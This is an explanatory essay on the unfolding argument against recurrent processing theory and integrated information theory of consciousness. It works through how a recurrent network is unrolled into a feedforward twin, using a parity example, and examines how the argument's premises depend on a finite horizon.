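# The unfolding argument: how it is built and what its premises assume

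## The theories under attack and the experiments behind them

The unfolding argument is an objection to theories that make consciousness depend on how the parts of a brain act on one another. "Consciousness" here means experience, such as seeing red or feeling a pain. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) starts from the mathematical fact that for any network whose signals travel in loops, some network without loops gives the same outputs for the same inputs. What a person reports seeing or feeling is an output. So if somebody claims that the looped network has experiences and its loop-free copy has none, no report from either network can support the claim. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or beyond the reach of science. Their two main targets are recurrent processing theory (RPT) and integrated information theory (IIT), which they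 credit with being among the first to make precise predictions about which systems are conscious.

### Networks with and without loops

A network here is a set of simple units, such as neurons or logic gates, that switch on and off depending on the signals they get from one another and from outside. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, describe two light detectors with only two units each, which makes them easy to draw.

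In the plain detector (light → D → O), light switches on D, D switches on O, and no signal returns to D. The other detector (light → D ⇄ P) has feedback. Two lights feed D, which needs at least two incoming signals to switch on. When both lights shine, D comes on, and P comes on one step later. P then sends a signal back to D, so a single light is enough for the next step. This detector's response to one light therefore depends on what it was doing shortly before.

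The straight-line detector is a feedforward network, in which signals pass only from earlier layers of units to later ones. The detector with the backward arrow is a recurrent network, in which connections form at least one loop, so a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. Brains contain many loops. Doerig and colleagues attribute this to efficiency, since a feedforward network usually needs many more units to do the same job and a brain has to fit inside a skull.

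### Masking and rivalry

To study consciousness in the laboratory, researchers look for situations in which a person sees something at one moment and misses it at another, although it has not changed. Any difference in the brain between those moments is a candidate explanation for the difference in experience.

Visual masking is one way to arrange this. The experimenter briefly shows a target, then another image, the mask. In the example Doerig and colleagues use, the target is an arrow shown for 14 milliseconds, and the mask is another arrow with a gap in its middle. People see the target clearly when there is a long pause between the two. As the pause shortens, the target fades and finally vanishes, even though it is still shown for 14 milliseconds. People's brains still process the arrow they don't see, because they report the mask's direction faster when both arrows point the same way.

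In binocular rivalry, what a person sees changes while the display, even its timing, stays the same. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe a display with a horizontal red grating for the left eye and a vertical green grating for the right. People see the red grating for a few seconds, then the green one, then the red again, rather than a mixture of the two. In one experiment the gratings flickered at different rates, which let researchers pick out the brain's response to each. Some areas of the cortex responded more strongly at the red grating's rate while the person was seeing red.

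The researcher knows which grating the person sees because the person says so or presses a button. In this debate, a report is anything a subject says or does that others take to show what the subject experiences. But Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, notes that people often rate a stimulus as unseen on a graded scale of awareness even when their other answers show that they can detect it, so where the line between seen and unseen falls depends on the question. Tononi and Koch also point to dreams, which people plainly experience whether or not anyone wakes them to ask.

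### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, developed RPT out of research on vision. When an image reaches the eye, signals sweep upward through the visual areas of the cortex, where neurons pick out edges, colours, directions of movement and even whole categories such as faces. All of this goes on just as well under anaesthesia or masking, so in Lamme's view none of it can be enough for seeing. But in those conditions the brain stops combining features, so it no longer groups the lines that belong to one object or separates the object from its background. According to RPT, combining features requires later processing stages to feed back to earlier ones, and a perception becomes conscious when they do.

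The main evidence comes from electrodes placed in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. The monkey looks at a screen full of short slanted lines. In one square patch the lines slant differently, so the patch stands out as a figure. A neuron in V1 responds to only a tiny part of the screen, and the experimenters kept that part the same whether it lay inside or outside the figure. The neuron's first burst of activity was also the same in both cases, but after about a tenth of a second its activity was higher if the lines belonged to the figure.

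Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, recorded this late difference in monkeys while they were awake and again under anaesthesia. Under anaesthesia the late difference disappeared, but the neurons' basic preferences did not change. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), the same researchers had monkeys detect a figure that was followed by a mask within a tenth of a second. At the intervals that made the figure invisible, the late difference disappeared entirely, but the first response did not change.

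So the late signal is present when the animal can see the figure and absent when it cannot. The researchers infer that the signal comes from feedback because figure-ground signals in V1 depend on higher areas, and a mask that arrives in time would interrupt the exchange between those areas and V1.

The wider claim that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness has long been disputed. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a commentary on Lamme, questions whether it is necessary, because people may consciously grasp the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone. It also questions whether recurrent processing is sufficient, because recordings show recurrent activity in visual cortex for objects the subject cannot see. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026) raises another difficulty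 by showing that a cue presented after a masked word can bring the word into consciousness. If the mask had already broken the local loops, it is hard to see how the late cue could restore them. A defender of RPT can answer that the cue sets off loops in higher areas. The study allows for this, but finds it unclear what such loops would have to do.

Recurrent processing can also occur without report. In the attentional blink, people who have just reported one target miss another that follows closely. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) compared the blink with masking and found that the blink left local recurrent processing intact, even though subjects reported not seeing the second target. Lamme is inclined to trust the neural evidence and say that these people see the target but fail to access and report it. This fits the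 view he had already defended in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that researchers should put neural and behavioural measures on an equal footing, instead of treating behaviour as the gold standard and fitting the brain data to it.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed IIT in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. He starts from experience, rather than from the visual system as Lamme does, and asks what a physical system would have to be like to have an experience. His argument relies heavily on the unity of experience. Tononi and Koch give the example of seeing the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a page, which is more than seeing HONEY and, separately, seeing MOON. They infer that the physical system behind an experience must also be a whole that does not reduce to its parts.

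Φ (phi) is Tononi's measure of this. A system's current state limits what the system could have been doing a moment ago and what it can do next. These limits, for all the units and combinations of units, make up the system's cause-effect structure. To calculate Φ, one cuts the system into parts by replacing the signals that cross the cut with noise, then works out the structure again. Φ is the size of the difference made by the cut that changes the structure least. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero, and according to IIT the system as a whole experiences nothing.

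The looped light detector has a Φ of 1, and Oizumi and colleagues accept that it is minimally conscious. They describe its experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". The straight-line detector has a Φ of zero because D affects O but O never affects D, and they conclude that no feedforward network is conscious, however large. But loops alone do not guarantee much consciousness. The cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it do not report being less conscious. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that this is because the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently.

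Evidence on the level of consciousness comes from sleep, anaesthesia and brain damage. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex and record the electrical response at the scalp. In a conscious person the response spreads widely and varies from place to place and from moment to moment. In deep sleep or under general anaesthesia it stays local or spreads everywhere in a stereotyped way. The perturbational complexity index quantifies this by measuring how far a computer can compress the recorded response. Tononi and Koch report that the index falls in every condition where consciousness is lost and was high in every conscious person tested up to then. Such measures are low in coma, intermediate in patients with minimal consciousness and highest in wakefulness.

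These results come from measuring a stand-in for Φ, because nobody can calculate Φ itself for anything as large as a brain. They also don't establish whether Φ is consciousness or only correlates with it. Doerig and colleagues accept that such measures may be good gauges of consciousness in humans. They explain this by arguing that integrating information is useful, so waking brains do a lot of it, and Φ rises and falls with consciousness without being the same thing.

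A more direct test gave IIT a mixed result. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), advocates of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they viewed images. Responses at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image did, in line with IIT, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation that IIT also required within that region. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026), a review, rates IIT as empirically grounded but notes that critics still contest some of its claims as unfalsifiable.

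### Structure and function

Doerig and colleagues call RPT and IIT causal structure theories because both hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts act on one another, whatever function the system performs. Lamme's RPT requires feedback that is actually happening. Tononi's IIT requires only that the parts could affect one another, and Oizumi and colleagues accept the odd-sounding consequence that a brain region could be conscious while none of its neurons is firing. On both theories, replacing the loops with a feedforward arrangement removes consciousness, even if everything the system does stays the same.

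A functionalist would deny this. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays among inputs, outputs and other internal states. An adding machine can run on brass wheels or transistors, and functionalists think of minds in much the same way. An example from neuroscience is global workspace theory, which says that a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. This description doesn't involve loops, although brains may well use them for the purpose. Tononi and Koch acknowledge how far IIT departs from functionalism. In their view, a digital computer that faithfully simulated a human brain would experience next to nothing.

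RPT is a less clear case than IIT. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, classes RPT as a functionalist theory because the pattern of causal feedback is part of the computation. Lamme's emphasis on perceptual organisation also gives some support to a functionalist reading. If grouping features into objects makes seeing conscious, and loops are merely how brains happen to do the grouping, then a loop-free network that did the same grouping should be conscious too. Doerig and colleagues read Lamme more strictly, as claiming that recurrence itself is what matters, and on that reading RPT belongs with IIT.

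### One fact, two morals

Advocates of IIT had already published the fact at the centre of the unfolding argument. Oizumi and colleagues drew a small recurrent network, with a Φ of 0.76 in the state shown, next to a feedforward network that gave the same outputs for at least four time steps. They built the feedforward network by passing each unit's state down a chain of extra units, which kept past states available without a loop. According to IIT, the recurrent network is conscious and the feedforward network is a "zombie", the philosophers' word for something that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing.

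Oizumi and colleagues accepted this and concluded that input-output behaviour cannot settle whether a system is conscious, so one has to look at how the system works. They also had independent reasons for distrusting behaviour. If it were the gold standard, they ask, on what grounds would anyone deny consciousness to a phone assistant programmed to report inner feelings, yet grant it to a brain-damaged person who can barely follow an object with their eyes? *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), a later version of the theory, repeats that an unconscious system can perform any behaviour that a conscious recurrent system performs.

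Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, a talk at a consciousness conference in Krakow, drew the opposite moral. If a recurrent network can account for masking, so can a feedforward one, and therefore recurrence is not necessary to explain what happens in masking. Nor is it sufficient, they argued, because the knee-jerk reflex runs through a recurrent loop and nobody experiences the processing. Their targets were IIT, Lamme's theory and Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, another account that gives recurrence a central place. The journal article followed in 2019, with Kathryn Hess as an additional author. By then the target was causal structure theories in general, functionalist theories were explicitly in the clear, and the argument had four numbered premises. In paraphrase they are:

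P1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on subjects' reports.

P2. For any recurrent system with a given input-output function, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa. (An input-output function is the rule that fixes which outputs a system gives for each sequence of inputs.)

P3. No experiment based on physical measurement can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.

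P4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

The argument concludes with a dilemma for defenders of RPT or IIT. A recurrent network might behave as people do in the masking experiment, answering "seen" when the pause is long and "not seen" when it is short. By P2 it has a feedforward twin, a loop-free network that gives the same answers. By P1 and P3, those answers are equally good evidence about both networks. If defenders grant that the twin can be conscious, their theory is false, since it ties consciousness to a structure the twin lacks. If they insist that the twin is unconscious, no experiment could ever support that claim, which puts the theory outside science.

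Advocates of IIT accept P2 and have published a version of it themselves. The argument is more open to challenge at the exception in P3, because someone could look inside the two networks and find loops in only one. P4 is meant to stop that observation from counting as evidence about consciousness, and it is the premise hardest to reconcile with what Lamme had been arguing since 2006.

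## Unrolling a recurrent network step by step

P2, the premise that every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart with the same input-output function, is a mathematical claim, and for a fixed number of time steps you can check it by hand. Doerig and colleagues defend it with universal approximation theorems, which show that both feedforward and recurrent networks with enough units can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired. So for any network of one kind, some network of the other kind computes nearly the same function. The theorems guarantee that such a network exists but don't specify its wiring.

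An older method, which engineers usually call unrolling, uses the wiring of a particular recurrent network to build a feedforward network. The new network's outputs exactly match the original's up to a number of time steps that the builder chooses in advance.

### From loop to layers

Suppose that time passes in steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write u(t) for the input at step t, x(t) for the network's state at that step, meaning the values of all its units, and y(t) for the output. Two rules then describe the whole network:

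x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

The function f computes the new state from the previous state and the new input, and g computes the output from the state. The loops are in f, because a unit's value in x(t−1) can affect its value in x(t). *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent* (Miller, 2018) and *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, describe recurrent networks in this form. Unrolling works for any f, but in the simplest networks f multiplies the previous values and the inputs by connection strengths, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum.

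The rule for x(1) refers to x(0), so the description also needs a starting state. It also needs a horizon T, the number of steps over which the feedforward twin has to match the recurrent network.

The twin has T copies of the network's units, one for each step. Copy 1 computes f from the input u(1) and fixed values equal to x(0), which take the place of the previous state. Each later copy t computes f from the input u(t) and the values of copy t−1. Every copy whose output matters has g attached to it. All the copies have the same connection strengths.

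A connection that carried a signal back to an earlier unit in the original network runs forward in the unrolled network, from one copy to the next. No path returns to a unit it has already passed, so the unrolled network is feedforward.

We can prove by induction that the unrolled network matches the recurrent one. Let X(t) be the values in copy t, and let X(0) be the fixed values that stand in for the starting state, so X(0) = x(0). Suppose X(t−1) = x(t−1) for some step t. Copy t then computes X(t) = f(X(t−1), u(t)) = f(x(t−1), u(t)) = x(t). So X(t) = x(t) for every copy up to copy T. The outputs match too, because g(X(t)) = g(x(t)) = y(t).

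The proof holds whether the units are simple switches or take continuous values, and for any sequence of inputs. It also holds for noisy units if the noise at each step is independent of the noise at the next and each copy has the same kind of noise. By the same reasoning, every sequence of outputs is then as probable in the twin as in the original. The proof does require that time comes in discrete steps and that each copy computes exactly f.

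The match also goes further than P2 requires, because copy t has the same internal values as the original at step t. The original's single set of units passes through T states one after another, whereas the twin has a separate set of units for each state.

P2 also includes the reverse claim, that a recurrent network can do whatever a feedforward one does. This is easier to show. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that adding connections can turn any feedforward network into infinitely many recurrent ones. For instance, adding a unit that feeds back to itself and drives nothing else creates a loop without changing the outputs.

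Converting a feedforward network into a recurrent one can make it smaller, but only if the feedforward network repeats the same operation, so that one set of units can do every repetition. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite Liao and Poggio's finding that residual networks, a successful feedforward design for recognising images, are formally equivalent to recurrent networks when certain connection strengths are forced to be equal. Residual networks trained under that restriction did about as well on standard tests as unrestricted ones.

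### Running parity

A small example shows the construction at work. The running parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. To keep track of it, a network has to store one value, s, and update it whenever a new input u arrives:

s(t) = s(t−1) XOR u(t)

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The starting state is s(0) = 0 because no 1s have arrived yet, and the output at each step is s(t).

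Threshold units are enough for this construction. Each one multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds up the results, and switches on if the sum reaches its threshold. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose the weights on s and u are a and b, and the threshold is c. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so c must be greater than 0. It has to switch on when only s is 1, so a must be at least c, and when only u is 1, so b must be at least c. But then a + b is at least 2c, which is more than c because c is positive, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

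Three units are enough for an example. In the notation below, square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

h1 = [s + u ≥ 1]

h2 = [s + u ≥ 2]

new s = [h1 − h2 ≥ 1]

Unit h1 switches on when at least one of s and u is 1, and h2 switches on only when both are. The third unit switches on when h1 is on and h2 is off, which happens when exactly one of s and u is 1. Its value goes back to h1 and h2 for the next step.

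Here is the recurrent network at work on the input 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Step | Old s | Input u | s + u | h1 | h2 | New s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The states are 1, 1, 0, 1, which is correct because the number of 1s read after each step is 1, 1, 2, 3.

The twin for T = 4 has four copies of the three units. Each copy takes up two layers, because h1 and h2 must settle before s can. The twin therefore has eight layers:

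| Layer | Units | Signals they receive | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 and h2 of copy 1 | constant 0, u(1) = 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | s of copy 1 | layer 1 | 1 |
| 3 | h1 and h2 of copy 2 | layer 2, u(2) = 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | s of copy 2 | layer 3 | 1 |
| 5 | h1 and h2 of copy 3 | layer 4, u(3) = 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | s of copy 3 | layer 5 | 0 |
| 7 | h1 and h2 of copy 4 | layer 6, u(4) = 1 | 1, 0 |
| 8 | s of copy 4 | layer 7 | 1 |

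Somebody recording from the recurrent network's s unit would find the values 1, 1, 0 and 1 at successive steps. In the twin, the same four values appear in four different s units.

### Counting the units

The twin in the table has 4 × 3 = 12 units and 22 connections, while the loop has three units and six connections. Each copy repeats all six connections, except that copy 1 has a constant instead of the two that carry the old s. The count of 12 units assumes that connections may skip layers, so that u(4), for example, can go straight to layer 7.

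In a stricter kind of feedforward network, each layer receives signals only from the layer just before it. If the whole string arrives at once at the bottom of such a network, the later inputs have to be carried up to the layers that use them. This can be done with relays, which are units that copy a value from one layer to the next, such as a threshold unit with a single input of weight 1 and a threshold of 1. Layers 1 and 2 each need relays for u(2), u(3) and u(4), layers 3 and 4 for u(3) and u(4), and layers 5 and 6 only for u(4). That makes 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 relays, which brings the network to 24 units in all (5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1, counted layer by layer).

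With skipping connections, the number of units grows with the horizon as 3T. With relays it grows as T(T + 2), because each further input has to be carried through two more layers than the one before. For a string of a hundred inputs, the loop still has three units, while the twin has 300 with skipping connections and 10,200 with relays. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte warn that many recurrent networks that would fit in a brain or a device become too large to build when unrolled.

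These numbers depend on the wiring of the parity network, and other wirings need fewer units. *Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how to fit a two-layer update into one layer by postponing the second layer to the next time step and merging it with the first layer there. For parity, this means leaving out s and feeding h1 − h2 from the previous step into h1 and h2. Each step then takes two units, and one more unit computes the final answer, so the twin needs nine units for four inputs if connections may skip layers. According to the lecture notes, the first step needs special care because it has no earlier step to take a value from.

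If only the final answer matters, the network doesn't need the intermediate states. Four threshold units can check whether the string contains at least one, two, three or four 1s. A fifth unit adds the first and third results, subtracts the second and fourth, and switches on if the total is at least 1. This two-layer network of five units always gives the same final answer as the loop, but nothing in it corresponds to the loop's intermediate states. So a twin need not be a copy of the original spread out in space. Unrolling works for every recurrent network, but it may not give the smallest twin.

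### Streams, windows and delay chains

A builder has to decide whether the inputs arrive all at once or as a stream. *More on Time and Neural Networks*, a set of course slides from Harvey Mudd College, uses the word "combinational" for networks that receive the whole input pattern at once. In a stream, u(1) reaches copy 1, u(2) reaches copy 2 a step later, and so on. A stream needs no relays, because later inputs don't arrive until their copies are ready for them. A masking experiment is naturally a stream, since the target comes before the mask.

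The builder must also decide when the outputs leave the network. If only the last answer matters, layer 8 is the only output layer of the parity twin. If an answer is due at every step, the s units of all four copies are outputs, and each answer is available as soon as it is computed. If all four answers must leave together from the top layer, the earlier ones need relays too, one for each remaining layer. The answer from copy 1 needs six, the one from copy 2 needs four, and the one from copy 3 needs two. These 12 further relays bring the strict version of the twin to 36 units.

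So far, the twin handles one string and then has finished. To run without stopping, it can take the current input into all its copies at once. At every step, each copy then combines that input with the state that the copy before it had one step earlier, while copy 1 always uses the constant starting state. If all the copies begin in the starting state, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives these values of s:

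| Step | Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copy 4 agrees with the loop at all four steps, copy 3 at the first three and copy 2 at the first two. Copy 1 is guaranteed to agree only at the first step; its match at the fourth is a coincidence. From step 4 on, copy 4 gives the parity of the latest four inputs. If the fifth input were 0, the loop would stay at 1 but copy 4 would change to 0, because the first 1 would no longer be among the latest four inputs.

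A delay chain, a row of relays that each copy their neighbour's value one step later, gives the same result in another way. Three relays keep the previous three inputs available when a new one arrives, so the five-unit parity network can work on all four. The eight units together give a new answer at every step, two steps after the latest input it depends on.

Oizumi and colleagues built a feedforward "zombie" whose chains of relays carried the past states of units rather than past inputs, with one relay for each past step the network needed. The zombie matched the recurrent network for every possible input over four steps, a total of 9⁴, or 6,561, cases. Doerig and colleagues use relays to sketch a loop-free global workspace, in which each layer copies its content to the next, keeping it available to other processes.

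Engineers also build fixed-window networks for their own sake. Miller gives the example of a feedforward language model that predicts each word from the 25 before it. It did better than a large recurrent model on a benchmark meant to reward long memory. The feedforward model was not made by unrolling the recurrent one, so the two are not exactly equivalent, but the result shows that a fixed window can be enough for a demanding task.

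### What breaks the match

The proof requires X(0) to equal x(0). For parity, if the twin's constant is 1 instead of 0, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, and every answer is wrong. The error persists because parity depends on every input since the beginning. The same problem arises when the recurrent network has been running before the comparison begins. The twin then needs the state the network has reached, either as new constants or as an extra input.

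A delay chain can also cause errors before the first T inputs have arrived, because its empty places usually count as 0s. This doesn't affect parity, since a 0 leaves the state unchanged. But some recurrent networks change their state even when the input is 0. The twin of a network that counts time steps, for example, would count the empty places as steps that had already passed. Such a twin needs a separate signal for "nothing has arrived yet", which holds the affected copies at the starting state.

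Timing can also go wrong, because every layer takes time. Suppose each layer of the parity twin takes one clock tick, so each copy takes two, but the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 arrive one per tick. Copy 1 receives its input at tick 1, but copy 2 is not ready until tick 3, when it receives the third input instead of the second. By the time copies 3 and 4 are ready, the string has ended. The twin has in effect received 1, 1, 0, 0, and its states are 1, 0, 0, 0.

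The builder can slow the inputs to one every two ticks, or send them along a chain of three relays, with copy 2 taking its input after one relay, copy 3 after two and copy 4 after three. Either way, every copy receives the right input, but the last answer comes later. Oizumi and colleagues faced the same delay in their example and assumed that signals pass between the first layers of the feedforward network faster than they do in the recurrent one, which makes up for the additional layers. Without some such assumption, a twin may give the right answers late, which matters if the time of an answer counts as part of the output.

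Missing relays are harder to notice. Suppose the whole string arrives at once, but the builder has left out the relays, so the inputs for copies 2, 3 and 4 are gone when those copies need them. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the twin then gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is wrong at the third step but right at the last. The faulty twin gives the right final answer for 8 of the 16 possible strings, those in which the last three inputs contain an even number of 1s. Someone who tests a few strings and looks only at the last answer might well conclude that the twin works. For a network this small, it is easy to run all 16 strings and compare every step.

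### Unrolling as a training method

Most people who work with unrolling use it to train recurrent networks. Training adjusts the connection strengths to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. In a feedforward network, backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to that error. To use backpropagation on a recurrent network, a program runs the network for a number of steps, stores the state at each step, and treats the stored states as the layers of the unrolled feedforward network.

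Backpropagation then computes a separate correction for each copy of a connection. Because the copies all stand for one connection in the loop, the program adds the corrections and applies the sum to that connection. This is backpropagation through time, which van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe as the most widely used way to train recurrent networks. Storing every state takes a lot of memory, so according to Miller, practically every program goes back only a limited number of steps.

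Someone who trains a network this way doesn't build the twin as a separate device. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte distinguish unrolling in time from unrolling in space. Unrolling in time gives a diagram of the order in which one small network does its computations, with the same units appearing repeatedly. Unrolling in space gives each step its own units and connections. In their example, three areas with feedback connections, run for three steps, become a row of nine areas with only forward connections. The unfolding argument needs the twin unrolled in space, because a diagram that lists the same units several times still describes a device with loops.

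### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between networks with and without loops is as old as the theory of neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wrote about "nets with circles", and in 1956 Stephen Kleene described such nets as finite automata, abstract machines that move between a limited number of states. The claim that a loop-free network can reproduce a looped one step by step is often credited to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who made it in 1969, but the earliest clear statement seems to be Frank Rosenblatt's.

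Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a network of simple units that he meant "first and foremost" as a model of the brain. *Principles of Neurodynamics*, published as a report for the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (Rosenblatt, 1961) and then as a book (Rosenblatt, 1962), sets out the theory of these networks. In one chapter, Rosenblatt compares perceptrons whose inner units connect to one another, so that activity can go round in loops, with a loop-free design made of a series of sets of units. Every set receives the same input from the senses, and every set after the first also receives signals from the set before it, delayed by one step.

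In this design, all the copies take the current input at once. Rosenblatt claims that the states of the k-th set "correspond exactly" to those of the looped network for the first k inputs, which is the pattern in the table above. He doesn't spell out the proof, but it is an easy induction. For the starting state, he assumes that all the inner units are silent when a sequence begins.

An earlier chapter covers the smallest case, in which two sets of units reproduce the first two cycles of the looped network, and mentions that more sets would reproduce more cycles. Rosenblatt writes that the series of sets would have to be infinitely long to match the looped network for all time.

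## How far the match extends

Doerig and colleagues' premise P2 states that any recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart, however long the system runs. Other writers have repeated it in that form. For example, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the feedforward system as a perfect emulation of the conscious one. But an unrolled system matches the original only up to its horizon, the number of time steps for which it was unrolled. When Tononi and Koch stated the mathematical fact themselves, they restricted it to computations with a maximum number of steps.

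With the horizon restored, P2 reads:

For any recurrent system that runs in discrete steps from a given starting state, and for any finite number of steps T, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for every sequence of up to T inputs.

In this version, one fixes the run length T before building the feedforward twin, so a longer run needs a different twin. Some recurrent networks have no single twin that matches them for runs of every length, although the published wording suggests that one exists.

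### Parity without a last input

The three-unit parity loop gives the right answer for strings of any length. Suppose a feedforward network of fixed size is meant to do the same. It has no loops, so an input stops affecting the output once its signal has travelled the longest path through the network. If that path takes D steps, the output at step t depends only on the inputs from step t − D to step t. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) defines a feedforward model by such a finite window.

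Suppose two strings of D + 2 inputs start with 1 and 0 respectively, and every later input in both is 0. Their parities are then 1 and 0. By the last step, the first input has dropped out of the window, so the network gives the same answer for both strings and gets one of them wrong. Adding layers makes D larger, but the network then fails in the same way on a longer pair of strings.

These errors are common. If each bit is a coin flip, the part of the string outside the window contains an odd number of 1s half the time, whatever the window contains. Any feedforward network is therefore right exactly half the time on strings too long for its window.

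Presenting the whole string at once doesn't help, because a fixed network has a fixed number of places to receive inputs. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) point out in *When philosophical nuance matters* that a lookup table, which lists an answer for each possible input, has the same limit. Only infinite depth would remove it, as Rosenblatt recognised. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) adds that neither infinite time nor infinite depth is biologically plausible, which is the best defence of the unfolding argument here.

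### Experiments end

A masking trial lasts about a second. If one step of the network stands for a millisecond, the trial takes 1,000 steps, an hour in the laboratory takes 3.6 million, and a life of 80 years takes about 2.5 trillion. All these numbers are finite, so for any experiment a defender of RPT cites, there is a feedforward network that would have given the same answers. P3 needs the same restriction as P2 and should say that no experiment of T steps or fewer can tell the two systems apart unless the experimenter looks inside them.

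A defender of RPT or IIT might reply that, once the builder has fixed T, the experimenter can run both systems for longer, and the twin may eventually give a wrong answer. This difference in behaviour does little to support either theory. Up to step T, both systems gave the same reports, including reports of seeing the arrow, although according to the theory only one of them saw anything. The twin's later failure is no evidence that its earlier reports were false. If the builder sets T beyond the original's lifespan, the two systems can't be compared after T at all.

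A theory could still hold that consciousness requires a capacity that would keep working however long the system ran. The finite twin lacks that capacity, so its reports would not refute the theory. But this claim differs from Lamme and Tononi's claim about loops, and no experiment on a mortal subject could confirm that the subject's capacity is unlimited.

These twins are only theoretical. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a network the size of a human brain might take "supra-astronomical resources" even for a few hundred milliseconds, and Doerig and colleagues agree that we will probably never see an unfolded cortex.

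Counting steps also assumes that a system runs in discrete steps. *Time consciousness* locates the core of the controversy in this assumption, since in the unfolding argument a system receives an input at one discrete moment and gives an output at another, whereas neurons change continuously. A builder can cut time into slices so short that little changes within any of them, but the twin then matches the brain only approximately, which leaves open how close the match must be for the argument to work.

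### What universal approximation proves

Doerig and colleagues cite one approximation theorem for each kind of network.

Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the feedforward theorem in 1989. For any continuous function with a fixed number of inputs, a bounded range for each input, and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a feedforward network with a single layer of units between its inputs and its output whose output differs from the function's by less than ε everywhere in that range. For functions that jump from one value to another, the error may exceed ε, but only on a set of inputs that the builder can make as improbable as desired.

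In 2006, Anton Schäfer and Hans Georg Zimmermann proved that a recurrent network can approximate any system that updates a state at each step and computes an output from that state. The approximation can reach any accuracy over a finite number of steps.

This route to P2 still depends on the horizon. The 1989 theorem covers functions with a fixed number of inputs, so applying it to a recurrent network requires choosing T and treating the inputs at steps 1 to T as T separate variables. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to parity on strings of unlimited length.

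The bounded range also matters. Suppose a network of units whose outputs level off for large inputs approximates u² for u between 0 and 1. By the time u reaches 1,000, every unit has levelled off and the network's output barely changes, while u² continues to grow. An experimenter who tests inputs outside the intended range can therefore find enormous differences.

Even inside the range, the theorem allows an error smaller than ε, so the match is generally not exact. An exact match is possible if there are only finitely many inputs. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, notes that a network with one unit for each possible input can reproduce a lookup table. For parity on 100 bits, this takes 2^100 units, about 10^30, whereas unrolling the loop takes 300. Unrolling gives P2 firmer support than the theorems do, because it yields an exact match at every step without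 needing a unit for every possible input.

A small error in the twin can be hard to detect in a consciousness experiment because reports are coarse. If a participant has to press one of two buttons, a slight error inside the twin changes the answer only when the original was close to switching anyway. People are also inconsistent near the threshold of visibility, and may report seeing an arrow on one trial and miss it on the next, so experimenters compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the answer is "seen" on 50% of trials with the original and 51% with the approximate twin. An experimenter would need about 39,000 trials with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference were a tenth of a percentage point, the number would be about 3.9 million.

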